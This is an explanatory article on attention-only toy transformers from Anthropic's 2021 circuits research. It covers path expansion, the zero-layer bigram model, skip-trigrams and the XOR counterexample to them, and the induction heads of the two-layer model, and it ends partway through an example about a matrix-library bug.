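# Attention-only toy transformers in Anthropic's circuits research

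## Why the MLP layers were removed, and the zero-layer model

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Training sets its weights, often billions of numbers, but nobody writes down the procedure that those weights carry out. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that procedure from the weights, roughly as a programmer might reconstruct source code from a compiled program. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, published in December 2021 by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, was an early attempt to do this for language models. They studied very small transformers with zero, one or two layers, built without the components called MLP layers. By comparison, GPT-3, a large model of the time, had 96 layers, each with an MLP. These attention-only transformers predict text poorly and nobody deploys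 them. Researchers study them because their weights can be multiplied out into tables that relate tokens to tokens.

### The parts of a transformer

The models are decoder-only, which means they process a text from left to right and at every position predict the next token from the text so far. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Neel Nanda, one of the 2021 paper's authors, gives the example of "antidisestablishmentarianism", which is five tokens when it has a space in front.

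The embedding matrix W_E turns each token into a vector, a list of 768 numbers in most of the 2021 models. That vector is the starting value of the residual stream at the token's position. Each layer then reads the stream and adds its output to it. No layer overwrites the stream, so a later layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. At the end, the unembedding matrix W_U converts the vector at each position into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

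A standard layer has attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which works on each position separately. In the MLP layer, one matrix expands the position's 768 numbers to 3,072, one for each neuron, a nonlinear function called GeLU acts on every neuron, and a second matrix brings the result back down to 768. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still describes the residual stream at any depth as the embedding plus everything the attention and MLP layers have added to it.

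The outputs of the heads within a layer also add up, although this is hard to see in the usual description of a transformer, which stacks the results of all the heads into one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix. Cutting that matrix into one block per head turns the same product into a sum, in which each head's result is multiplied only by its own block. The heads in a layer therefore have no effect on one another, and a researcher can study them one at a time.

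### What a single head computes

Write x_j for the residual stream vector at position j. A head computes its output at position i in three steps. It multiplies every vector by a value matrix, giving v_j = W_V x_j, which typically has only 64 numbers. It averages these values using attention weights A_ij, which say how much position i draws on position j; the weights for each i are positive, sum to one, and are zero for positions later than i. Then it multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O. Put together:

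h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij (W_O W_V x_j)

If position 5 gives a weight of 0.9 to position 2 and 0.1 to position 1, the head adds to position 5 nine-tenths of W_O W_V x_2 and one-tenth of W_O W_V x_1. Elhage and colleagues write the same thing for all positions at once as

h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) x

where the sign ⊗ means that the two matrices act on different sides of the array x. A mixes positions, and W_O W_V transforms the vector at each position.

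The product W_O W_V is the head's OV circuit, which determines what an attended token contributes. The attention weights A depend on x through a separate product, W_Qᵀ W_K, called the QK circuit. The attention score between two positions is the dot product of the query W_Q x_i at one and the key W_K x_j at the other, so up to a constant scale factor, A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x). Queries and keys appear only in this combination, so the QK circuit is the matrix to study. The current token affects where the head attends, but once the attention weights are set, a source token makes the same contribution whatever token is at the destination.

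### Freezing attention, and why GeLU gets in the way

The softmax inside A is nonlinear, so an attention-only transformer is not a linear function of its input. To get around this, Elhage and colleagues imagine running the model once on a text, recording every head's attention pattern, and then running it again with those patterns held fixed. The second run only multiplies by constant matrices and adds, so the logits are a linear function of the tokens. The whole product can then be expanded into a sum of separate routes from input to output, a method called path expansion that is demonstrated later with the one-layer model.

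The linear function holds only for that text, because a different text produces different attention patterns. But the OV matrices stay the same for every text, and the QK matrices account for the patterns. The analysis therefore covers the whole model, apart from a complication with normalization discussed below.

This trick does not work for an MLP layer. In attention, the nonlinearity only sets the weights of an average and leaves the content being averaged unchanged. GeLU acts on the content itself. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones close to zero, so its output for a sum is not the sum of its outputs. Suppose one route through the model contributes +1 to a neuron's input and another contributes −1. The neuron receives 0, and GeLU(0) is 0. Applying GeLU to each contribution separately would give about 0.84 and −0.16, which add up to 0.68. Path expansion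 works by crediting each route with its own share of the output and adding the shares, which GeLU makes impossible.

The algebra still covers a good part of a one-layer model with an MLP. It runs without trouble up to the neurons' inputs, which in Elhage and colleagues' notation (W_I is the MLP's input matrix, and W_OV is short for W_O W_V) are

W_I W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_I W_OV^h W_E)

The first term shows how much each possible current token excites or inhibits each neuron. The second shows the same for tokens that reach the neuron through head h. The computation is linear again after the GeLU, so the unembedding times the MLP's output matrix gives the effect of each neuron's activation on every logit. A researcher can therefore read what drives a neuron and what the neuron promotes. They must still work out what each of thousands of neurons represents and, in deeper models, how the neurons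 of one MLP layer affect those of the next.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" (2021) gives two reasons for leaving out MLP layers. Attention heads raised problems that earlier work on vision networks had not met, and they were easier to explain in isolation. The researchers had also made little progress on understanding MLP neurons. In theory, these neurons looked promising because an activation function that works on each neuron separately should encourage the network to align meaningful features with single neurons. In practice, the researchers struggled to form hypotheses about them, except for some about 5% of the way through a model that often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. They wrote, "This is a major weakness of our work." In a February 2023 follow-up note, Chris Olah, who had led the project, still called it the paper's biggest weakness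 and repeated the group's guess that the cause was superposition, in which a network has more features than neurons, so features share them. Later progress on neurons is covered in the discussion of how far the findings generalize.

### How much of a transformer the simplification discards

MLP layers have more parameters than attention layers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard method for counting them. In a model of width 768 with 12 heads of dimension 64, each head has four matrices (query, key, value and output) of 768 × 64 weights, so the 12 heads have 4 × 768², or about 2.36 million. The MLP has two matrices of 768 × 3,072 weights, which makes 8 × 768², or about 4.72 million. The MLP therefore has two-thirds of the layer's roughly 7.08 million weights. This count excludes biases, normalization and the embedding matrices.

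Even the attention layers' third of the parameters overstates what an attention-only analysis can explain in a full model, because many attention heads interact with MLP layers, as Elhage and colleagues point out. Two later changes have shifted the balance of parameters further towards the MLPs. Grouped-query attention, which Llama 3 uses and Barez and colleagues list among the current variants, reduces the number of attention weights by having several heads share their keys and values. DeepSeek-V3 replaces the single MLP with a mixture of experts, in effect many MLPs, with each token using only a few.

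### The 2021 models

The toy models have 12 heads of dimension 64 per layer, for a width of 768, apart from one example with 32 heads of dimension 128. They can process up to 2,048 tokens at once. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" refers to Kaplan and colleagues for the training data. Their dataset came from web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three karma (roughly, net upvotes), and contained 20.3 million documents, or about 23 billion tokens. Kaplan and colleagues also found that transformers of many shapes follow a single curve relating loss to parameter count, and that models with fewer than two layers were among the few that clearly departed from it. Those models had MLPs, but the finding is still a reason for some caution about the shallowest toy models.

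Attention by itself ignores the order of tokens, so models need to add position information separately. Many models add a position vector to the residual stream at the start. The 2021 models instead add it in every layer, just before the query and key matrices. Position can then affect where a head attends, while the residual stream and the values carry only information from tokens. This keeps position out of the tables, but it also rules out some algorithms that other transformers can use, in which heads pass positions to one another.

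The equations above omit biases, the constant vectors that real layers add. This is harmless because one can reproduce any bias by giving the residual stream an extra dimension that always equals one, and because most biases in an attention-only model end up as a constant added to the logits.

Layer normalization is more awkward. Whenever a layer or the unembedding reads the residual stream, the model first subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned offset. Only the division is nonlinear, so Elhage and colleagues fold the other three steps into the neighbouring matrices. They treat the division as a scale factor that varies by position and multiplies every route through that point by the same amount. A strictly linear second run has to hold these factors fixed along with the attention patterns. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge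 that the varying factors also make it hard to compare the importance of routes that pass through different normalizations.

Later evidence suggests that ignoring normalization was reasonable. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni and Schaeffer (2025) removed it from every GPT-2 model with some fine-tuning, and the loss of the largest, GPT-2 XL, rose by only 0.03. However, a group of "confidence neurons" in GPT-2 became inactive without normalization, so the original models presumably used it. A researcher who ignores normalization in an unaltered model could miss mechanisms like this one.

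### The zero-layer model

Without any layers, the embedding feeds straight into the unembedding:

T = W_U W_E

The product is a table with about 50,000 rows and 50,000 columns, with one entry for each pair of current token and possible next token. The model has no attention heads to bring in information from earlier positions, so its prediction depends only on the current token.

It follows that the best it can do is learn bigram statistics, the frequencies with which one token follows another. Training minimizes the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. For a current token b the model has only one set of probabilities q(c|b) to offer, the same at each occurrence of b. If a fraction p(c|b) of those occurrences continue with c, the average loss after b is

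−Σ_c p(c|b) log q(c|b)

which is smallest when q equals p. The ideal logits are therefore log p(c|b), plus any constant for each b, since the softmax cancels constants.

This invented example has three current tokens and three possible continuations. Each cell gives the continuation's probability and, in brackets, its natural logarithm, which is the ideal logit.

| Current token | next: "York" | next: "car" | next: "engine" |
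|---|---|---|---|
| "New" | 0.80 (−0.22) | 0.15 (−1.90) | 0.05 (−3.00) |
| "a" | 0.01 (−4.61) | 0.79 (−0.24) | 0.20 (−1.61) |
| "steam" | 0.01 (−4.61) | 0.09 (−2.41) | 0.90 (−0.11) |

If an article on early motoring has already used the phrase "steam car" ten times, a zero-layer model with these logits still assigns 90% probability to "engine" and 9% to "car" after the next "steam".

A real zero-layer model can only approximate its table, because the full table has 2.5 billion entries and the two matrices have about 77 million weights between them. The table is also asymmetric, since "York" often follows "New" but "New" seldom follows "York". For this reason W_U should not be the inverse of W_E, despite its name. Some models, including GPT-2, set W_U to the transpose of W_E. Nanda objects to this in his glossary for the same reason. In a zero-layer model, it would force the score for "York"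 after "New" to equal the score for "New" after "York".

The product W_U W_E also appears in every deeper transformer. The final residual stream is the embedding plus whatever the layers added, and the unembedding is linear, so the logits always include W_U W_E as a separate term. Elhage and colleagues call this term the direct path. It depends only on the current token, so it can only affect bigram predictions. In a deeper model it need not match the bigram table, because other components predict parts of that table too. The direct path tends to cover the bigrams those components don't predict. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Obama" after "Barack", which no general rule of grammar would predict.

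In full transformers, the direct path seems to account for a fairly small share of bigram prediction. *Bigram Subnetworks* (Chang and Bergen, 2025) searched GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to a billion parameters for the smallest set of weights that still reproduces bigram predictions when all the others are set to zero. About 10 million weights were enough regardless of model size, with the largest concentration in the first MLP layer. The search left the embedding and unembedding matrices intact, so every candidate included the direct path, yet still needed those extra weights to match the bigram table closely. An attention-only model has no MLP layers, so W_U W_E presumably handles more of the bigram prediction.

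## The one-layer model: path expansion and skip-trigrams

One attention layer lets a model use the ten earlier mentions of "steam car" that a zero-layer model has to ignore. Elhage and colleagues described the one-layer model as a bigram table plus a large set of skip-trigrams, patterns of the form "A … B C" in which an earlier token A changes the probability that C follows the current token B. They derived this description with a short piece of algebra. The algebra is correct, but a 2023 counterexample showed that the description leaves out part of what the layer can do.

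### Multiplying out the layers

The model applies three operations in turn: it embeds the tokens, runs the attention layer and unembeds the result. Menon (2025), in *Some Structures in Transformer Architectures*, writes this as a product, with t for the text (each token as a list of zeros with a single one), Id for the identity and W_OV^h for head h's OV circuit:

T(t) = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_h A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id ⊗ W_E) · t

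The Id in the middle bracket carries the existing residual stream forward. We can expand the product with the rule (P ⊗ Q)(R ⊗ S) = PR ⊗ QS, which means that matrices that mix positions multiply each other, and so do matrices that act on the vector at each position.

Following the Id through the middle bracket gives Id ⊗ W_U W_E, the direct path already familiar from the zero-layer model. Following head h gives A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E). The whole model is the sum of these:

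T(t) = (Id ⊗ W_U W_E) t + Σ_h (A^h ⊗ W_U W_OV^h W_E) t

At a single position i, this means

logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_OV^h W_E) t_j

where j runs over positions up to and including i. With 12 heads the sum has 13 terms, one for each route that a token can take to the output. The attention weights A^h_ij still depend on the text, and the later dispute turns on this dependence.

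Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021) derived the same structure nine months earlier in *Attention is not all you need*. In their version, a path goes through one of the H heads at each layer or skips the layer, so a model with L layers has (H + 1)^L paths, which again gives 13 here. They used the decomposition to prove that stacked attention layers without skip connections or MLPs rapidly make the vectors at all positions identical, and argued that the short paths created by skip connections prevent this. Elhage and colleagues credited them, and saw their own contribution as using this kind of mathematics to understand what a trained model does.

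### Two tables per head

Each head's term depends on two matrices that relate tokens to tokens. One is W_U W_OV^h W_E, the OV circuit extended to the vocabulary at both input and output. Its column for a source token lists how much attending to that token raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. The other is W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_E, which gives the attention score for every possible pair of current and source tokens, and so determines A^h.

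A skip-trigram combines one entry from each table. Elhage and colleagues found, for example, the skip-trigram "Israel … K" followed by "nes". The QK table has a high score for attending from "K" to "Israel", and the OV table has a high value for "Israel" promoting "nes". Together they help the model spell "Knesset", Israel's parliament.

Each table has 2.5 billion entries, as many as the zero-layer model's single table. Twelve heads with two tables each, plus the direct path, make 62.5 billion entries, all generated by about 79 million weights. Nobody can read tables of this size in full, so the researchers searched them for the largest entries. The entries still need careful interpretation, because a head may have a weight of zero for a useful pattern that another head already covers, and QK scores for different current tokens are not on a common scale.

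A few heads depend mainly on position. One attends to the current or previous token, largely regardless of what those tokens are, so a table of tokens reveals little about such a head. In a model with position vectors in its residual stream, position also enters every term of the expansion. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) expands a one-head model of this kind, which requires splitting the QK circuit, the OV circuit and the direct path into token and position parts.

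### Most heads copy

The largest entries mostly showed copying. When a head attended to a token, its OV circuit raised the probability of that same token and, to a lesser extent, of similar ones. The QK circuit restricted the head's attention to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, based on general statistics. Elhage and colleagues called this copying from earlier text a very primitive form of in-context learning.

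Some heads copied words that the tokenizer had split. The name " Ralph" with a space in front is a single token, while "Ralph" directly after an opening quotation mark becomes "R" and "alph". A head at "R" attended back to " Ralph" and promoted "alph". It could do this only because training had stored that particular triple in the weights.

To count copying heads without inspecting billions of entries, the researchers used eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix M is a vector v that M only rescales, so that Mv = λv, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. Here M is the extended OV table and v is a weighted combination of tokens, such as plural nouns with positive weights and singular nouns with negative ones. If λ is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination, which is a kind of copying. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative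 ones, and many complex ones. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, gives a formula for the summary score:

Σ λ_i / Σ |λ_i|

It equals 1 when every eigenvalue is positive and is close to 0 when positive and negative ones balance. The calculation takes little compute despite the size of the table, because everything a head moves passes through 64 dimensions, so M has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues. These are the same as those of a 64 × 64 matrix made by multiplying the factors in a different order.

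By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in the one-layer model were copying to a significant degree. But positive eigenvalues do not guarantee that a head copies. Take an invented vocabulary of two tokens and this OV table:

| | Attending to "cat" | Attending to "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on "cat" | +5 | +4 |
| Effect on "dog" | −2 | −1 |

Its eigenvalues are 3 and 1, so it gets a perfect score of 1. Yet the head promotes "cat" and suppresses "dog" whichever of the two it attends to. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the table's diagonal, which holds each token's effect on itself, so a positive total guarantees only that tokens promote themselves on average. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged this problem. They also looked at the diagonal entries directly, checked how often a token promoted itself more than any other, and inspected the tables by hand. All of these checks supported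 the same conclusion, so the finding that most heads copy seems sound, even if the exact count of 10 depends on the choice of test.

### "Keep … in bay"

Splitting each skip-trigram between two tables also causes a characteristic error. The QK table relates the source token to the current token, the OV table relates the source token to the next token, and neither relates all three. Elhage and colleagues compare this to writing a function f(a, b, c) as the product f₁(a, b) f₂(a, c).

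Suppose a head helps with both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its OV column for "keep" must promote "mind" and "bay", say by 5 and 4. If the head gives "keep" a weight of 0.6 when the current token is "in", it adds 3 to "mind" and 2.4 to "bay". If the weight is 0.5 when the current token is "at", the head adds 2.5 and 2. The current token changes the size of the two boosts but cannot change their ratio, so the head also promotes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

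Errors of this kind were very common in the tables. The direct path can offset some of them by making "bay" less likely after every "in", whether or not "keep" came earlier. Elhage and colleagues did not measure how much the errors increased prediction loss. *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) proposes an architectural remedy, a form of attention with terms for three tokens at once, so that "keep" and "in" can together make "mind" more likely without doing the same for "bay".

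### Four strings that skip-trigrams cannot predict

In 2023 Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that a one-layer model can do more than any set of skip-trigrams. His example is a language with only four strings:

ACQT, ADQF, BCQF, BDQT

The task is to predict the fourth letter from the first three. The answer is T if either the first letter is A or the second letter is D, but not both, and F otherwise, which makes the task a version of XOR. No single earlier letter helps predict the answer, because T and F are equally likely after any one of them.

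Skip-trigrams fail because their effects add. Let a, b, c and d be the amounts by which each letter favours T over F when attended to from Q, and let q be the contribution of Q itself. The strings ending in T require a + c + q > 0 and b + d + q > 0, so a + b + c + d + 2q must be positive. The strings ending in F require a + d + q < 0 and b + c + q < 0, so the same total must also be negative, which is impossible.

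One attention layer with two heads does solve it. Shlegeris gave the heads these scores for attention from Q, along with what each head writes when it attends to a letter:

| Letter | Head 1 score | Head 1 writes | Head 2 score | Head 2 writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −100,000 | nothing | 100,000 | nothing |
| B | 100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |
| C | 0 | T | 0 | F |
| D | 0 | F | 0 | T |
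| Q | −100,000 | nothing | −100,000 | nothing |

ACQ contains no B, and head 1 gives A and Q very negative scores, so nearly all its attention goes to C and it writes T. Head 2 attends to A and writes nothing, so the answer is T. In ADQ, head 1 attends to D and writes F. When the string starts with B, the heads swap roles. Head 1 attends to B, and head 2 writes F for C or T for D.

The softmax makes this possible. If s_ij is the score from position i to position j, the attention weight is

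A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

and the sum in the denominator covers every available token. B writes nothing, but its presence takes the attention that C or D would otherwise receive. A term that looks like a fixed rule about C and Q therefore also depends on B. The scores need not be anywhere near 100,000, either. With 10 and −10 in their place, head 1 still gives B a weight of more than 0.9999.

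A softmax head's attention weights must sum to one, so the head switches off by attending to a token that contributes nothing. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that one-layer softmax models need such a resting place for tasks in which they should respond only to a trigger. One of its lemmas shows that the start-of-text token must then write almost nothing. The effect of repeating a word depends on its score relative to the resting place's score, so researchers can't predict it from the word's score alone. If the resting place scores 0 and a matching word scores 10, one occurrence of the word takes nearly all the attention and a second adds almost nothing. If the resting place scores 5 and the word scores 0, one occurrence gets less than 1% of the attention and a second nearly doubles that share.

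Shlegeris also gave a hypothetical example of how this might matter in a real language model. A head might promote related nouns in news articles, but attend strongly to Python keywords whenever they appear and write nothing as a result. Someone who listed its largest skip-trigrams would find the nouns but miss that the head writes nothing in source code. Participants in a Redwood research programme tested the approximation, and Shlegeris reported, without giving figures, that bigrams and skip-trigrams described the model somewhat but not excellently.

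### Competition, and whether the data matter

Chris Olah accepted the example and said he had not realised that competition for attention could produce this behaviour, but he did not think it refuted the paper. He had always thought of a skip-trigram as a pair of entries in the QK and OV tables, with the QK entry measuring how strongly the pattern competes for attention. He compared the tables to a list of how strongly proteins bind to one another, which is still correct when one protein blocks another by binding more strongly. He said the paper's phrase "independent skip-trigram models" meant that the heads work independently of each other, not that the skip-trigrams within a head do.

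This defence holds for the mathematics, since Elhage and colleagues defined attention with the softmax and noted that it depends on every possible source token. It works less well for their statement that all the parameters were now "contextualized and understandable". In Shlegeris's example, head 1's score of 0 for C makes sense only relative to the scores for A, B and Q, because adding the same number to all four would leave the attention weights unchanged.

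The two men disagreed more deeply about whether anyone can understand a model without looking at the data it runs on. Shlegeris doubted it, because he thought a network's internals depend closely on facts about its data. In his four strings, for instance, exactly one of A and B always appears, and the way the two heads alternate depends on that. Olah was happy to use data as an aid and agreed that only some outside standard can mark "keep … in bay" as an error. But he wanted explanations that also hold on unfamiliar inputs, because his main concern was whether models stay safe on them. He recalled an early attempt at Anthropic to explain how language models do arithmetic by studying them only on arithmetic expressions. The researchers found clear patterns, but these didn't hold on ordinary text, where the same components were often mainly doing other things.

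Both are partly right about the four-string model. The tables determine the output for any input, including inputs outside the language. For example, given CQ with neither A nor B, head 1 writes T and head 2 writes F, and the two outputs cancel. But the tables do not show which combinations occur, and without knowing that, a reader cannot tell why the scores are arranged as they are.

### Trained models that use the competition

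Shlegeris set his weights by hand, so his example doesn't show whether training finds such solutions. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a case where it did. The researchers trained a one-layer, two-head model on sequences containing two signal tokens, each a number from 1 to 4, and the correct output depended on the pair. One head learned to attend to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1, while the other learned the reverse order.

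Given a 3 and a 4, the first head attends to 3 and promotes the outputs for pairs containing 3, except the pair with 2, because it would have attended to 2 if 2 were present. The second head attends to 4 and promotes the outputs for pairs containing 4, except the pair with 1. Only the output for 3 and 4 gets a boost from both heads. A single head with at least four dimensions can solve the task without this scheme, and the heads here had five, so the model learned to use competition although it did not need to.

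The same toy-model write-up describes how Anthropic researchers got around the factoring error, also by using two heads. In the earlier example, the first head attends to the current token and promotes "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at". The second head cancels that boost unless "keep" is present to draw its attention away. Each pattern then gets its own completion, so the factoring error limits a single head but not the whole layer.

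Adhikari's experiment used indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence such as "When John and Mary went out, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Adhikari reduced it to six-token strings: a start token, two names, one of the names again, a marker and the answer. With six possible names, there are 60 strings. The models had an eight-dimensional residual stream and no MLPs or normalization. A single head narrowed the answer to the two names in the string but gave each about 50% probability. Two heads in one layer reached 100%.

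One head attended about equally to the two opening names and promoted both. The other attended to the repeated name and to the opening name that differed from it, and its output was mostly the correct name minus the incorrect one. Adding the two outputs cancels the incorrect name and doubles the correct one.

Adhikari presents the result as similar in spirit to Shlegeris's argument, arguing that skip-trigrams cannot do this task. That is true of skip-trigrams that ignore position, but a purely additive rule that uses position would also solve these fixed strings, by promoting both names in the opening pair and demoting the name in the third slot. The perfect score is therefore weaker evidence than the XOR example. The attention patterns are more telling than the score, because the second head's target changed with the order of the names. The version trained without position information is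 also more telling, because it still reached about 70%, while knowing only which two names are present would give 50%.

### In what sense anyone understands the model

Elhage and colleagues claimed to understand the one-layer model only in the way one might understand a giant linear regression or a large database from its contents. They wrote that there was "no longer any algorithmic mystery", but far too much detail for anyone to hold in their head.

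The comparison with a database still works reasonably well, because the tables and the softmax formula together specify everything the layer does, even in the counterexample. The comparison with linear regression fails because a feature's coefficient in a regression has the same effect whatever the other features are, whereas here B can take attention away from C. XOR is a standard example of a function that a linear model of the separate inputs cannot represent.

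Later work at Anthropic has moved towards what the regression comparison leaves out. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained wide replacement layers to imitate the attention layers of language models, and found some heads that implement specific skip-trigrams, though the results were messy. They also found evidence that where a model moves information from is linked to what it moves, and that researchers should study the two together. In their view, the core unsolved problem was why models attend where they do.

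## The two-layer model: composition and induction heads

Each second-layer head reads a residual stream that already includes the outputs of twelve first-layer heads. Elhage and colleagues use the term composition for a later head using something an earlier head wrote. Without composition, a second layer would only add twelve more heads for skip-trigrams, but composition let their two-layer model learn a short, general procedure of finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting the token that came after it.

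### 169 paths to the logits

Path expansion works as it did for one layer, with an extra bracket for the extra layer. Write H₁ and H₂ for the sets of heads in the two layers:

T = (Id ⊗ W_U) · (Id + Σ_{h∈H₂} A^h ⊗ W_OV^h) · (Id + Σ_{g∈H₁} A^g ⊗ W_OV^g) · (Id ⊗ W_E)

With 13 choices in each layer, there are 13 × 13 = 169 paths. One is the direct path and 24 go through a single head, exactly as in the one-layer model. The other 144 go through a first-layer head g and then a second-layer head h, and have the form

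(A^h A^g) ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_OV^g W_E)

Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head, because the expression has the same form as an ordinary head's. Its attention pattern is A^h A^g and its OV circuit is W_OV^h W_OV^g. For example, if g and h both attend to the previous token, the virtual head moves information from two tokens back. With a third layer, the model would have 36 single heads, 432 pairs and 1,728 triples. The researchers thought larger models might use virtual heads for small jobs that don't need a whole 64-dimensional head, such as tracking the tense of a passage.

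### Three kinds of composition

Virtual heads come from V-composition, in which the later head's values are computed partly from the earlier head's output. This changes what information the later head moves from a position, but not which positions it attends to, because values do not enter the attention scores.

Q-composition and K-composition can change where the later head attends. In Q-composition, the earlier head's output helps form the later head's query at the current position. In K-composition, it helps form the keys at the source positions. Neither appears among the 169 paths in the expansion, because both act through the attention patterns A^h, which the expansion holds fixed.

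To see them, one has to expand the attention scores as well. If x_i is the residual stream at position i after the first layer, a second-layer head's score from position i to position j is, up to scaling,

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK^h x_j

Both x_i and x_j are sums of 13 parts, an embedding and 12 head outputs, so the score has 169 terms. One compares the two embeddings directly, 12 involve only Q-composition, 12 only K-composition, and 144 both.

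Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly each pair of heads composes from the weights alone. For K-composition the measure is

‖W_QK^h W_OV^g‖ / (‖W_QK^h‖ ‖W_OV^g‖)

where ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. They subtracted the value expected for random matrices of the same shape. The resulting diagram showed only one substantial kind of composition: K-composition between a single first-layer head and a few heads in the second layer. A software bug had distorted the diagram, but this connection survived the correction. The first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, and a little to the current token and the one two back.

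### The induction circuit

Suppose a text has "steam" at position 5, "car" at position 6 and "steam" again at position 40. The two layers then predict "car" in three steps.

1. At position 6, the previous-token head attends to position 5 and writes a transformed copy of "steam" into the residual stream. Position 6 now holds "car", from its own embedding, and a record that "steam" came just before it.
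2. At position 40, the induction head forms its query from "steam". Its key matrix reads the part of the stream where the previous-token head wrote, so the key at position 6 stands for "steam". The query and key match, and the head attends to position 6.
3. The induction head's OV circuit reads "car" at position 6 and raises the logit of "car".

The head does not attend to the earlier "steam" because the key at position 5 represents the word before it. If the match gives position 6 a score of 10 and the other 39 available positions score 0, position 6 receives about 99.8% of the attention. When the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the start-of-text token and adds almost nothing.

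In symbols, the term of the score that does the matching is

t_iᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK^h W_OV^g W_E) t_{j−1}

where g is the previous-token head. The product in brackets is another table relating tokens to tokens, but it compares the current token with the token before the source. For induction, its entries need to be high where the two tokens are the same.

An induction head can repeat a pair of tokens that never occurred together in training because, unlike the one-layer model's copying heads, it does not rely on stored statistics about which tokens plausibly follow a token such as "steam".

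### How the 2021 paper checked the account

To test the induction heads on text where ordinary word statistics could not help, the researchers drew a sequence of random tokens from the vocabulary, repeated it three times and looked at where the heads attended. From the second repetition on, the heads attended to the token that had followed the current token in the earlier copy, even though the text looked nothing like the training data.

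A second check applied the eigenvalue test for copying to both circuits. An induction head's OV table should have mostly positive eigenvalues because the head copies, and so should its matching table, because the head looks for identical tokens. All the induction heads scored near the maximum on both. The result is not explained by how Elhage and colleagues selected the heads, a possibility they considered. They had picked heads with large K-composition, but a large matrix product can just as well have negative eigenvalues.

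They also checked whether the 144 virtual heads might matter together even if no single one did. A virtual head is a term in an equation, so nobody can simply switch it off. They got around this by running the model repeatedly on the same text:

1. Record every head's attention pattern.
2. Run the model with those patterns held fixed. Save each head's output, but add nothing to the residual stream. The loss is that of the direct path alone.
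3. Run it again with the same patterns, adding the outputs saved in the second run. Those outputs came from bare embeddings, so the loss now reflects the direct path and the 24 single heads. Save the new outputs.
4. Run it once more, adding the outputs saved in the third run. The second-layer outputs now include what they read from the first layer, which restores the virtual heads.

The virtual heads' contribution, measured by the improvement between the last two runs, was small. Single heads, especially those in the second layer, accounted for most of the overall improvement. This result is not evidence against Q- or K-composition, because the fixed attention patterns already include their effects. For example, the test counts an induction head that found its target through K-composition as a single head.

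### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, the key for "car" at position 6 depends only on "car" and its position, so it contains no information about the "steam" that came before. A head at the second "steam" can attend to the first one, but this only retrieves "steam".

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved a formal version of this intuition in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. They showed that a one-layer transformer with h heads, embedding dimension m and p bits of precision can solve the task on every sequence of length n only if hmp grows at least in proportion to n. A two-layer transformer can solve it with a fixed number of heads, a fixed embedding dimension and precision that grows only as log n.

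The proof uses a guessing game. Alice holds k bits, Bob holds a number between 1 and k, and Bob must name the bit at that place after receiving one message from Alice. She must send at least k bits, because she doesn't know which one he needs. Now the two of them write a sequence together. Bob puts a marker before each of Alice's bits, a question mark at his chosen place and a 0 everywhere else, and the sequence ends with another question mark. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob's number is 2, they get

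0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?

The token after the earlier question mark is the answer, so a transformer that performs induction also wins the game. In a one-layer transformer, each head's output at the final position is a weighted average over all positions. Alice can summarise her positions with their weighted average (m numbers) and their total weight (one number), and Bob can combine these with his half. Her message for all the heads takes roughly hmp bits. She needs at least k bits, so hmp must be at least proportional to k, and therefore to n.

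The theorem allows any function to act on each position before and after the attention layer, so adding an MLP would not help. However, it describes how model size must grow with sequence length, and it does not rule out induction in the 2021 one-layer model at its own context length. With 12 heads, 768 dimensions and an assumed 16 bits of precision, the product of the three (hmp) is 147,456, far more than the model's 2,048 positions. The lack of induction heads in small one-layer models probably has as much to do with what training can find as with what the architecture can represent. Sanford and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which one-layer models were hard to train on an induction task that two-layer models learned.

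*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each and no MLPs are enough for basic induction. In its construction, the first layer needs only relative position, and the second needs only the similarity between tokens. The 2021 circuit divides the work between its layers in the same way.

### The bug in the composition diagram

Some time after publication, the Anthropic researchers found an error in a library that Olah had written for fast calculations with large matrices. The library reordered the factors of a matrix product, a shortcut that works for eigenvalues but not for the Frobenius norm. For example, take

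A = [1 0; 0 0] and B = [0 1; 0 0]

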